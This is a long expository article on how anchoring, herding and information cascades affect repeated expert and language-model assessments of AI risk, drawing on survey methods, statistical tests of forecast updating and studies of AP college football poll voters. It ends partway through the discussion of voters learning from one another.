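# Anchoring and herding in repeated assessments of AI risk by experts and model judges

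## What anchoring and herding are, and how AI risk comes to be assessed repeatedly

Anchoring and herding are errors that can enter an estimate when people make it more than once or alongside others. Both matter for forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence because researchers now repeatedly ask experts when machines will match human workers at every task and how likely a catastrophe is. Nobody can check most of the answers yet, so readers can only see whether they change.

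Suppose a machine-learning researcher tells a survey team that human-level AI will arrive in 2060. After a year of fast progress, the team asks her again and she says 2058. That two-year change might be exactly right. If she already expected fast progress when she said 2060, she has little reason to change her forecast. But she may also have remembered her old answer and lowered it slightly, or read that most of her colleagues say something close to 2060 and not wanted to stand out. The survey team cannot tell from her answer which explanation is true.

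### Anchoring

Anchoring means giving an earlier number more weight than the information in it justifies. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the classic demonstration. Subjects watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% in the group that saw it stop at 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

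The two psychologists attributed this to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the number at hand and adjust too little. People can also anchor on a number they produce themselves. In another of their experiments, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The right answer is 40,320. Both groups had multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little from that partial result.

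The error is easy to see with the wheel because its number is worthless. The researcher's 2060 reflects what she knew last year, so staying near it may be sensible. She is anchoring only if she stays closer to it than that information justifies, which takes statistical tests to detect. An earlier number can even help. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems that grade text, cites research on human raters in which seeing earlier scores improved calibration when individual ratings were noisy.

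### Herding and convergence

Herding means moving one's stated judgment toward other people's judgments by more than their information justifies. A forecaster's private belief may not change with the stated one. For example, she may believe an AI milestone will arrive in 2035 but publish 2050 to avoid embarrassment. Here too, some movement is reasonable. If fifty colleagues say 2040, and several of them have worked with unreleased systems, a researcher who said 2060 has reason to move her estimate earlier. She has much less reason to do so if forty-nine of them copied the date from the fiftieth.

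Convergence is a fall in the spread of estimates between rounds, whatever its cause. The term implies no judgment of the people who gave the estimates.

Anchoring, herding and a narrowing spread of estimates can each happen without the others. If everyone in a group repeats last year's date out of habit and never looks at anyone else's, they are anchoring, but the spread stays the same. Suppose instead that half the group work in companies where people usually say 2030, and half in universities where they usually say 2070. If everyone drifts toward their neighbours' dates, they are herding, but the group as a whole spreads out. Estimates can also converge without anyone making an error, for example when a new result settles an old argument. The spread can even narrow without anyone changing their mind, if the people with the most extreme dates stop responding.

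Readers can mistake a steady median for settled expert opinion and a narrowing range for growing knowledge. The second mistake is easy to make even with a carefully drawn chart. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a large survey of AI researchers, the confidence band around the average forecast is narrower than in the previous year's survey. The researchers explained in a note that the band narrowed because a larger sample had made the estimate of the average more precise, not because respondents' predictions had converged.

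Agreement also makes people more confident than it should when those who agree are not independent. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people trust a prediction more when its inputs are consistent with one another, although inputs that duplicate each other make for worse predictions than independent ones. If ten experts have all read the same published median, their estimates duplicate each other at least in part. This matters because such estimates could affect regulation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, hope that regulators will use figures like theirs to define how much expected harm is too much, though they advise against relying on the exact values for now.

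### Where the earlier number comes from

A number can influence a person's judgment only if it reaches them. It may be their own earlier answer, the group's earlier answer, or a figure in the question itself.

People who forecast in public have the hardest time escaping their own earlier answers. The AI Futures Project, a group known for its scenarios of rapid AI development, says in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it intends to revise its published forecasts regularly as evidence comes in. Anyone, including the forecasters, can compare each update with the previous one. That might tempt the forecasters to stay consistent, or it might equally tempt them to show that they are responsive to new evidence.

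People learn the group's answer from published results, discussion, or an organiser's summary. For most well-known questions about AI, they can find it with a web search.

Figures in the question get less attention, though they are very common. Even a basic forecasting question contains one. An organiser can name a probability and ask for the year ("when is there a 50% chance?") or name a year and ask for the probability. Organisers also add background figures for people who do not know the facts. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, gave respondents a baseline of 2% when it asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in future. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the 2% came from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to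 6.6%, and the organisers now use the midpoint, 4.1%, which is about twice the figure respondents were given. A baseline like this is informative, and forecasters would be wrong to ignore it. But if they rely on it too heavily, their answers will all shift towards it and bunch together, even though none of them has seen anyone else's.

Some patterns look like anchoring but can arise even when forecasters haven't seen earlier forecasts. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, recalls "Platt's Law", the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about thirty years away. New forecasters could keep repeating this pattern for decades, because thirty years is close enough to interest an audience and far enough off that the forecaster will probably have retired by then.

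### Repeated surveys of AI researchers

The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It is a repeated cross-section, meaning that the organisers put their questions to a mostly new sample each time. For the 2023 round, they wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the questions have stayed almost entirely identical, which allows comparison over time.

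Few respondents have an earlier answer of their own to stick to. Alexander counts 45 repeats among the 740 or so people who took part in 2022, about 6%, so if the median in such a series hardly moved, people sticking to their own answers could explain very little of it. But plenty of researchers will have seen the group's earlier forecasts, because the 2016 survey was among the most discussed scientific papers of the following year. The invitations also link to past surveys. Critics suspected that these links might attract people who worry about extinction, and AI Impacts replies that the linked pages do not put that risk in the foreground. The links could also cause anchoring. The 2023 invitation linked to the abstract of the 2016 paper, which is all about timelines, so an invitee who clicked could read the old forecasts minutes before giving a new one, though most people may well not have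 clicked.

The organisers have some protection against the influence of figures in the question. They randomly assign respondents to a form that fixes the year or one that fixes the probability, so they can at least see how much the wording matters, and they stress that it matters a lot.

### Panels and tournaments

In a panel, the same people answer in each round, so researchers can follow individuals, but each person may also remember their earlier answer. A study can combine a panel with new respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), for example, reports a survey from late 2019 that included newly contacted researchers and a small panel of people who had already answered in 2016.

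The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is much larger. Its first three waves included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters (people selected for a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. Each monthly wave has five or six questions, mostly new ones, so for some time the same people were mostly answering different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the organisers repeated a question from the first wave, nine months earlier, on how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. By then the institute had published the first wave's results, so panelists could look up everyone's forecasts, and some may have remembered their own. The next wave had questions directly about AI's dangers, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026),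 on the chance of deadly events caused by AI.

Some of the panel's questions make herding harder to define. No official statistic shows whether "artificial general intelligence" exists, so the organisers ask for the probability that more than half of the panelists will one day agree that it does. Because the group's opinion is part of what forecasters have to predict on such a question, moving toward it can be good forecasting.

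Tournaments go further and make influence part of the exercise. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months of forecasting on existential and catastrophic risks. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage deliberation that rewarded participants for accurate predictions and for written arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate. Rewarding such arguments assumes that participants read one another and sometimes change their minds. Herding and honest persuasion can both result from this reading, so a shift in the forecasts alone is not enough to tell them apart.

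### Delphi studies that fill in risk models

A Delphi study collects expert judgments in structured rounds. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) traces the method to the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and describes its usual course. Experts receive briefing material and independently write down their estimates and reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of where they agree, where they differ and what the outliers argue. The experts then revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the estimates converge. This stopping rule is a problem here because estimates can converge through herding as well as through learning.

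In AI safety, researchers use such studies to estimate quantities for which no statistics exist. Murray and colleagues built models of cyberattacks in which the expected damage depends on the number of attackers, how often they try, how likely each step is to succeed and how much harm follows. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate how these factors would change as AI systems grew more capable. For a single ransomware scenario, each expert had to provide 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability. The experts first worked alone, so only their first-round estimates were made without the group's influence. They then discussed each other's figures and reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters. Afterwards, each expert gave a second and final set of estimates.

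These experts can see their own first estimates, those of the other eight, and a baseline for the world without AI assistance, but the researchers do not ask them to agree. An earlier study of the same kind, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), explains that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and prompt critical thinking, and that the organisers use arithmetic to combine estimates that still differ. This removes the formal pressure to converge but not the social pressure.

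*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a small check on how readily an expert accepts a given number. The designers sent one reviewer twelve baseline probabilities, three of which they had falsified and supported with false reasoning. He objected to all three. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check covered only one reviewer and three false numbers, and a reviewer who catches a wrong figure can still rely too heavily on a plausible one.

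### Models that score the same item again

In the last setting, the assessors are language models, which are computer programs that have learned from a vast body of text how to continue whatever text they receive. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. The prompt is the text that a user or another program supplies. The context window is the text that the model can take into account while it produces an answer, including the prompt, any attached documents and the conversation so far. Usually, nothing carries over from one request to the next unless the surrounding software puts it back into the context window.

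A model judge is a large language model that scores or classifies an item, a practice researchers often call "LLM-as-a-judge". In an iterative judge pipeline, a model judge scores an item again after a revision, or after another judge has scored it. Suppose a draft gets 3.1 out of 5, below the pass mark of 4, so a program rewrites it and sends it back for another score. Kapetanovic and colleagues list several ways the 3.1 can still be in the context window: as a tag on the revised draft, a label from an earlier stage of the process, or the judge's own previous verdict. In their experiments, the tag contained only an attempt number and a prior score. People who build such systems often assume that each judgment is independent of the last, but that assumption failed for most of the models in the study.

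The texts in those experiments were mainly summaries, computer code, stories and factual answers, so the findings do not necessarily apply to judgments of risk. But models are already used in assessing AI risk. Murphy and colleagues report that the organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel use human and model judges together to score the reasons that forecasters write. Murray and colleagues had a model stand in for cybersecurity experts. They gave it the baseline values and five personas, which are role descriptions in the prompt meant to make copies of one model answer as different experts.

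With models it is possible to write down exactly what the assessor sees. Lorenz and Fritz, who run whole Delphi studies with simulated panelists, express the estimate of panelist *j* in round *r* as

*q*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>(*r*)</sup> = *M*(*Q*, *E*, *π*<sub>*j*</sub>, *F*<sup>(*r*−1)</sup>)

where *M* is the language model, *Q* the quantity to estimate, *E* the evidence, *π*<sub>*j*</sub> the persona and *F*<sup>(*r*−1)</sup> the anonymous summary of the previous round, which is empty in the first. The group's earlier answer has its own place in the formula. The panelist's own earlier answer has none, and gets in only as part of the summary or when the operator keeps the conversation history. Between one quantity and the next, the operator can keep that history or wipe it. Keeping it makes related estimates more coherent, and wiping it makes them more independent of earlier answers.

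No organiser can wipe a human expert's memory in this way. But even a reset model may have been exposed to the earlier numbers, because its training data may have included published forecasts. Lorenz and Fritz therefore chose studies published after the models' training data ended for their comparisons with human cybersecurity experts.

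## How to tell bias from sensible updating

Nobody can directly observe how much a forecaster's evidence should have changed her forecast. Economists and psychologists therefore build simple models of anchoring and herding, work out what pattern each would produce in a series of forecasts, and look for that pattern. Most of these patterns can also have causes other than bias.

### Moving only part of the way

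In the simplest model of anchoring, each new forecast is a mixture of the old forecast and the answer that current evidence supports:

*f*(*t*) = *λ* *f*(*t* − 1) + (1 − *λ*) *b*(*t*)

Here *f*(*t*) is the forecast in round *t*, and *b*(*t*) is the answer supported by all the evidence the forecaster has in that round, including what she knew in earlier rounds. So *λ*, which is between 0 and 1, is the extra weight she gives her old answer just because she gave it.

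Suppose the researcher who said that human-level AI would arrive in 2060 has a *λ* of 0.6, and the evidence now supports 2040 and continues to. Her next answer is 0.6 × 2060 + 0.4 × 2040 = 2052, followed by 2047.2 and then 2044.3. After three rounds, she has covered most of the distance to 2040. But her revisions of 8, 4.8 and 2.9 years are all in the same direction, and each is 60% of the one before. A colleague who had seen only her first revision could have correctly predicted the direction of the next.

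In practice, new evidence arrives between rounds, so *b*(*t*) changes. Each revision is then *λ* times the previous revision plus (1 − *λ*) times the change in *b*(*t*). If the changes in the evidence are unpredictable, the pattern still appears as a positive correlation between successive revisions.

### Predictable revisions

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed testing whether past forecasts of a fixed event predict the next revision. He calls a forecast efficient if it uses all the information available when the forecaster made it. That information includes past forecasts, so they should not predict how an efficient forecast will be revised. For example, a forecaster who expects her number to be lower on average next month should lower it now.

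The test requires neither the outcome nor an outside opinion on the evidence, so it is attractive for questions about AI that may stay open for decades. Forecasters have failed it in both directions. Fifty of Nordhaus's 51 tests on economic and energy forecasts showed a positive correlation, while *Is Metaculus slow to update*, an analysis of about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, found that daily changes in the community's forecast tended to reverse. Reversals can come from overreaction or from noise, such as when someone types 70% instead of 60% and corrects it the next day.

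The test's logic applies to probabilities and means. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

A forecaster's median can move in a predictable direction even when she updates sensibly. Suppose she sees a 60% chance that current methods will lead to human-level AI in 2035 and a 40% chance that they will fail and it will take until 2075. Her median year is 2035 and her mean is 2051. In a few years she will find out whether the methods work. If they do, her mean will fall by 16 years, and if they don't, it will rise by 24. The expected change in her mean is zero, because 0.6 × 16 = 0.4 × 24. Her median, however, will either stay at 2035 or move to 2075. She knows in advance that it can only move to a later year, but she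 still has no reason to change it today. AI surveys often report median years, so a series of medians that keeps moving in one direction does not by itself show an error.

Even probabilities can drift in one direction for long stretches. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, considers forecasts of whether an event that could happen on any day, such as the death of a head of state, will happen before a deadline. On most days the event doesn't happen, and the forecaster lowers her probability slightly. Very occasionally it does, and the probability jumps to 100%. The many small falls and the rare large rise average out to zero, but most individual records show only a steady decline.

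Even without a deadline effect, a rational forecaster can usually move in one direction. Lewis imagines a forecaster who gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election. Because she thinks Macron is the favourite, she expects the next news to favour him. Good news might take her to 63%, and bad news, which would surprise her more, to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, her expected change is zero, so she is updating rationally even though she will usually move up.

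This is an acute problem for forecasts of human-level AI, because it had not arrived when any of the forecasts so far were made. Someone who believed that it had a 2.3% chance of arriving in any given year would always put the median arrival date about thirty years ahead. Her forecasts would fit Platt's Law exactly, with the date moving one year later each year, even though she was not biased.

To separate real sluggishness from this kind of drift, researchers need many questions, including some where the rare jump occurred. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, pooled Nordhaus's test across events to give it more power when each event has only a few forecasts. Pooling helps less with AI because the questions are not independent. When a company releases a surprisingly capable model, thousands of forecasts may move the same way at once, which is statistically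 closer to one observation than to thousands.

### How much movement is too much

Researchers can also check how much a person's probability estimates move in total. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that a rational person who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be getting more certain. For a probability *π*, they define uncertainty as *π*(1 − *π*) and movement as the sum of the squared changes in *π*. They prove that a rational person's expected movement equals the expected fall in her uncertainty.

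Their example is a person who watches two tosses of a fair coin and keeps track of the chance that both will be heads. She starts at 25%, so her uncertainty is ¼ × ¾ = 3/16. If the first toss is heads, she moves to 50% and then to either 100% or 0%, and her movement is 5/16. If it is tails, she drops to 0%, and her movement is 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which matches her initial uncertainty, as it should. In their models, someone who underreacts to evidence moves too little for the certainty she gains, and someone who overreacts moves too much.

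This test is of little use for most existing data on AI timelines. Augenblick and Rabin show that a single record of very small changes can never prove that someone is irrational. An expert who has said 5% for ten years may have seen no evidence that justified a change. They also show that when people report an expected value, such as a year, no amount of movement is too large or too small in itself. A researcher would also need to know how uncertain the forecasters were each time, so the test cannot be applied to a survey that collects only best-guess years.

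Language models are easier to test because researchers can put hundreds of questions to the same model. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had models reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online debating forum and whether a conference would accept particular papers. A separate model judge rated the belief expressed at the start and end of the reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted the regression

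Δ*b* = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>1</sub> *b*<sub>prior</sub> + *ε*

where *b*<sub>prior</sub> is the belief at the start, Δ*b* is the change by the end and *ε* is random error. They call the slope *β*<sub>1</sub> the Martingale Score. For a rational reasoner it should be zero on average. A positive score means that beliefs that started high tended to go higher than those that started low.

He and colleagues found predictable updates across models, prompts and subjects, and on questions with checkable answers, higher scores went with lower accuracy. They call this pattern belief entrenchment, and it differs from the partial adjustment in the formula for *λ*. The researcher who goes from 2060 to 2052 is moving toward the evidence too slowly, whereas an entrenched model moves further in the direction it already leaned. The forecasting questions came from general prediction sites, so the result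 shows a tendency in how models reason, and its size could differ for judgments of AI risk.

### Rational members and a sluggish average

When the members of a group each have different and imperfect information, their average forecast can fail Nordhaus's test even if every member passes it. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) built a test around this possibility in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*.

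Suppose five researchers all expect human-level AI in 2060. Each then does a private study of the question, and the studies give 2020, 2030, 2040, 2050 and 2060. If each researcher trusts her study exactly as much as her earlier view, she should move halfway towards it, so the new estimates are 2040, 2045, 2050, 2055 and 2060, which average 2050. Each researcher is right to move only halfway, because a single study can be far off. But much of the error in the studies cancels when someone combines them, so a person who had seen all five would have moved to about 2043.

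Suppose each researcher carries out another study of the same quality in each of the next two rounds, and the studies again average 2040. The group's full series of averages is then 2060, 2050, 2046.7, 2045, while the anchored researcher's series was 2060, 2052, 2047.2, 2044.3. Nobody could tell from these numbers which series came from anchoring.

Individual records of revisions can distinguish bias from sensible updating if they cover enough questions. Anchoring makes a member's revisions predictable from her earlier ones, which rational updating does not. Panels provide such records, but on a single question about AI, the panelists may all be responding to the same surprise.

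Coibion and Gorodnichenko test whether the average forecast should have moved further in the direction of its latest revision. The test requires known outcomes, so researchers could apply it to short-term questions about AI, such as next year's benchmark scores, but not yet to the arrival of human-level AI.

### The pull of the group

A similar formula describes herding:

*s* = (1 − *h*)*x* + *hm*

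The forecaster privately believes *x*, sees the group's number *m*, and states *s*. The number *h* measures how strongly the group influences her beyond what the group's information justifies.

Suppose five experts estimate what percentage of a certain kind of cyberattack will succeed once attackers have AI assistance. Their first-round estimates are 2, 5, 10, 20 and 43%, with a mean of 16% and a median of 10%. An organiser shows them one of those figures, and they all move halfway towards it, so *h* is 0.5. The true figure later turns out to be 18%.

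| | Estimates (%) | Mean (%) | Squared error of the mean | Average squared error of the experts | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 2, 5, 10, 20, 43 | 16 | 4 | 223.6 | 219.6 |
| Pulled to the mean | 9, 10.5, 13, 18, 29.5 | 16 | 4 | 58.9 | 54.9 |
| Pulled to the median | 6, 7.5, 10, 15, 26.5 | 13 | 25 | 79.9 | 54.9 |

In both cases the gap between the lowest and highest estimates halves, from 41 points to 20.5. When the organiser shows the mean, the group's mean stays at 16%, so its error doesn't change. When the organiser shows the median, the group's mean falls to 13% and its error grows, though the error would have shrunk if the truth had been 10%. Estimates of small risks are often lopsided like these, with a few people far above the rest, so the organiser's choice of summary can shift the result without adding any information about the risk. The choice also affects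 groups that report medians. In this example, showing the mean raises the median from 10% to 13%.

The last three columns of the table obey an identity that holds for any set of estimates. If *c* is the mean of *n* estimates *x*<sub>*i*</sub> and *θ* is the truth, then

(*c* − *θ*)² = (1/*n*) Σ(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *θ*)² − (1/*n*) Σ(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *c*)²

The squared error of a group's mean estimate equals the average squared error of its members minus their diversity, which is the average squared distance between their estimates and that mean. Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls this the diversity prediction theorem.

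The identity shows how herding can be mistaken for learning. After the experts move toward the mean, their average individual error falls by almost three quarters, so an organiser who scored them one by one would conclude that the exchange had worked very well. But diversity has fallen by exactly the same amount, so the group's forecast is no better. Wild guesses raise individual error along with diversity, so the identity is not a reason for groups to seek disagreement for its own sake.

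### Information cascades

Herding in this sense is a mistake, but a group can also copy a wrong answer without any member making a mistake, as two papers showed independently in 1992. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people who choose one after another between two neighbouring restaurants. They all start out believing that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine of them have private information in favour of B, but the first to choose has information in favour of A and goes there. The second person infers this, and it cancels out her own information, so she relies on the initial odds and also chooses A. Her choice reveals nothing about what she knew, so everyone after her reasons the same way, and all 100 go to A even though B is almost certainly better.

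Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often such a sequence goes wrong. Their model can be applied to safety reviewers who decide in turn whether an AI system is safe. The system is initially equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each reviewer runs a private test that gives the right result two times in three. She sees earlier reviewers' verdicts but not their test results, and she flips a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

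Ines decides first and follows her test, so Tom can work out from her verdict what her test showed. He gives the same verdict if his own test agrees, and flips a coin if it disagrees, because the two results then cancel.

Suppose Ines and Tom have both said "safe", but Ruth's test indicates "unsafe". Ruth's result cancels Ines's, which leaves Tom's verdict. Tom probably had a "safe" result, since he would always say "safe" after a "safe" result but only half the time after an "unsafe" one. Ruth therefore puts the chance that the system is safe at 5/9 and says "safe" against her own test. She would have said "safe" whatever her test showed, so Sam, the next reviewer, learns nothing from her verdict. He is in the same position as Ruth and makes the same choice, as does everyone after him. This is an information cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own evidence and copy those before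 them.

If the system is safe, Ines and Tom both say so with probability 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9, and a correct cascade begins. They both say "unsafe" with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, and a wrong cascade begins. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they disagree, their verdicts cancel, and the next pair starts afresh. Correct cascades therefore outnumber wrong ones by five to two, so the group ends up wrong about 29% of the time, compared with 33% for a single reviewer working alone. A hundred reviewers in a row are hardly better than one, although a majority vote on a hundred or so independent tests would almost never be wrong.

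When each person's information is weak, following others improves accuracy very little. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, calculate that if each person's information is right 55% of the time, the cascade is wrong 43.4% of the time, compared with 45% for someone who decides alone. They also point out that the order of the signals matters, since everyone accepts if two good signals come before two bad ones and refuses if the bad ones come first.

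Cascades are also fragile because they rest on the evidence of the first few people, so a modest piece of public news can overturn them. A long-standing consensus that suddenly reverses may have been based on little evidence, although strong new evidence can also reverse a well-founded one.

How well the model fits AI assessments depends on what people can see of earlier judgments. If Ines and Tom published probabilities instead of verdicts, Ruth could work out both their test results, and no evidence would be lost. The model therefore fits a chain of pass-or-fail reviews better than a survey in which thousands of researchers give numerical dates in no particular order. Where it fits, Banerjee's analysis supports collecting some judgments in isolation. He finds that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might agree to keep the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

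### Protecting a reputation

People in a cascade want to be right. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows that managers who want to look competent may also copy other managers and ignore their own valuable information.

Bikhchandani and Sharma explain the argument with two investment managers who decide in turn on the same project. Competent managers all receive the same useful information, while incompetent ones receive noise. Nobody, including the managers, knows who is competent. If the second manager contradicts the first, employers have reason to doubt both, since two competent managers would have agreed. If she copies the first manager and the project fails, employers can blame bad luck that would have misled any competent person. She therefore copies the first manager regardless of her own information.

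Scharfstein and Stein thought that this kind of herding arises only if competent people tend to make the same errors. In a comment on their paper, also called *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that it can arise even if everyone's errors are independent. Once one outcome looks more likely than the other, predicting it is the safer way to appear competent, even for someone whose own evidence points against it.

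An AI researcher who publishes an unusually early date is in a similar position. If she alone is wrong, people may doubt her judgment, but if everyone else is wrong too, they may decide that the question was hard. It is unclear how strongly this argument applies to distant dates, because employers in the model see how the project turned out before they judge the managers, while a forecast for 2060 may never embarrass the person who made it. Comparing what the same experts say anonymously and under their own names offers a partial check. Anonymity weakens the reputational motive but does not affect memory or honest learning, so a gap between the two sets of answers would point to reputation.

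### Matching the explanations to the data

These models lead to different expectations about how forecasts change, how far apart they are and how accurate they become.

| Explanation | Revisions | Spread | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on one's own answer | Repeatedly in the same direction | Old disagreements last too long | Lags behind the evidence |
| Herding | Toward the group's number, with the largest moves by those furthest away | Narrows | Individuals can improve while the group does not |
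| Dispersed information | Predictable for the average but not for individuals | Can widen at first | The average lags behind the pooled evidence |
| Information cascade | Later people copy earlier ones until public news intervenes | Almost disappears | Little better than one person's |
| Reputational herding | Toward the visible consensus, mainly in named answers | Narrows in public more than in private | Private knowledge is missing |
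| Common evidence | Toward the answer the evidence supports | Often narrows | Improves if the evidence is good |

Anchoring keeps forecasts apart and herding pulls them together, so each can mask the other. If all forecasters see the same evidence and respond fully, they should agree at once. If they anchor with *λ* = 0.6, 60% of each disagreement remains in the next round. A panel that both anchors and herds could therefore converge at a believable rate even though both biases are distorting its forecasts.

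Random error can also look like herding. Some people with extreme first answers will have misread the question or guessed carelessly, and their next answers will usually be closer to the middle even if they have seen nobody else's. If random error is the only cause, other people will make similar errors in the next round, so the overall spread should stay about the same.

Common evidence is harder to rule out because it can produce exactly the same numbers as herding. Suppose the experts who said 2, 5, 10, 20 and 43% never see one another's answers, but all read a new study that puts the figure at 16% and rightly give it half the weight. Their new estimates are 9, 10.5, 13, 18 and 29.5%. They would have reached the same estimates by moving halfway toward the group's mean, which is also 16%. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding". In their example, investors all move out of shares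 because interest rates have risen, without imitating one another. They warn that it may be impossible to separate spurious herding from real imitation in market data.

Herding and sensible updating produce different numbers only when the evidence points somewhere other than the group's answer. If the study had put the figure at 30%, the expert at 20% would have moved up by updating on it but down by herding toward the group's 16%. Such cases may be uncommon, because new evidence will often point close to where a well-informed group already is. Researchers can separate the two more dependably by choosing at random who sees the group's answer. Everyone can still read the same studies, so any extra movement toward the group among those who saw its answer must come from seeing it. Researchers still have to work out how much of that movement the group's information justified.

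## Sports polls and judging panels

Surveys about AI seldom provide the data that these tests need, but a weekly poll on American college football does. More than 100 university teams compete each season, and each plays only a small share of the others, so results alone cannot rank them all. Since 1936, the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, has therefore asked sports journalists to rank the teams.

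The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) describes the procedure. More than 60 journalists each rank their top 25 teams, and a team earns 25 points for each first-place vote, down to one point for each 25th-place vote. The journalists submit their first ballots in August, before any team has played, and revise them every week until the season ends in January. Before each revision, they can look up the previous poll.

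Stone (2008), in *Testing Bayesian Updating with the AP Top 25*, explains why the AP football poll suits a study of how experts change their minds. A team plays at most one game between ballots, so voters get one important piece of news about it at a time. They have watched football for years and know roughly how often a strong team beats a weak one by 20 points. Their individual ballots are public, so a researcher can follow each voter through the season. By contrast, a respondent may read dozens of papers between two surveys on AI timelines, and the organisers don't know which.

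The poll also has a weakness, because the AP never defines what the ranking measures. One voter may rank teams by how good she thinks they are, and another by what they have achieved so far that season. Voters also get no reward for being right, although they value their place on the panel. In 2006 the AP removed a voter mid-season after he mistook a win for a loss.

### Reactions to wins and losses

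Stone compared each revised ballot with the one a rational voter would have submitted. He treated a voter's final ranking as the right answer for that voter, because by January she has seen every game. He estimated from past scores how often teams of different final ranks beat one another, and by how much. He then used Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate where each team should have moved after each game.

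He did this for 64 voters over the first seven weeks of the 2006 season, starting from 11,200 rankings. For 58 voters, his calculated rankings were closer on average to the voter's final ranking than the voter's own revised ballots were, but the difference was statistically significant for only 24.

Voters overreacted when top-ten teams lost, moving them down by 6.7 places on average when the calculated drop was 3.4. They underreacted slightly when teams ranked 11th to 25th lost, moving them down by 4.0 places when the calculated drop was 4.7.

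Stone traces the difference to how firmly voters should have held their earlier opinions. The best few teams are usually much better than the rest, so one defeat should not count heavily against them. Further down, the teams are hard to tell apart. Voters told Olson, in *Even with due diligence, AP Top 25 voters know preseason ballot is an educated-guessing game*, that 20 to 30 teams probably deserve consideration for places 11 to 25. A team there can reasonably drop several places after one bad game. Voters seem to have missed this distinction and reacted instead to how conspicuous the news was, and a famous team's defeat is among the most conspicuous results.

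The same explanation fits Stone's other results. Voters gave teams too much credit for winning at home, where winning is easier. They also paid too little attention to the margin when a team beat a weak opponent, although the best teams win such games by more. In *Voter Bias in the Associated Press College Football Poll*, Coleman, Gallo and colleagues (2010) examined 65 voters' ballots from 2007 and found a similar preference for simple facts. After allowing for a team's strength, they found that voters gave too much weight to its number of losses and to whether it had lost the week before.

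Anchoring alone cannot explain this pattern, since a voter who stayed too close to her earlier ballot would underreact to every result. The errors also did little to make the published poll less accurate. In the early weeks of the 2004 to 2006 seasons, it missed the final ranking by 6.30 places on average, compared with 6.33 for Stone's calculated version. Voters know things that his calculation left out, such as injuries, and combining their ballots pools that knowledge. But combining ballots did not remove the mistake that most voters shared, so the published poll still dropped top-ten teams about three places too far after a loss.

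Stone's method detects overreaction better than anchoring. Suppose a voter rates a team too highly in August and, out of habit, still does in January. The method treats her January ranking as the truth, so her slowness to move the team down looks correct. The method therefore cannot detect anchoring that lasts all season.

### Learning from other voters

In *Bayesian Social Learning, Conformity, and Stubbornness*, Stone and Zafar (2010) asked whether voters follow one another too much. They extended the method to the 2006, 2007 and 2008 seasons, with over 30,000 observations, and added the published poll to the information a rational voter would use. Adding the poll made the calculated rankings more accurate, so voters had something to learn from their colleagues. The average distance between the calculated rankings and voters' final rankings fell from 3.49 places to about 3.3, while the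 voters' own ballots were 3.68 places away.

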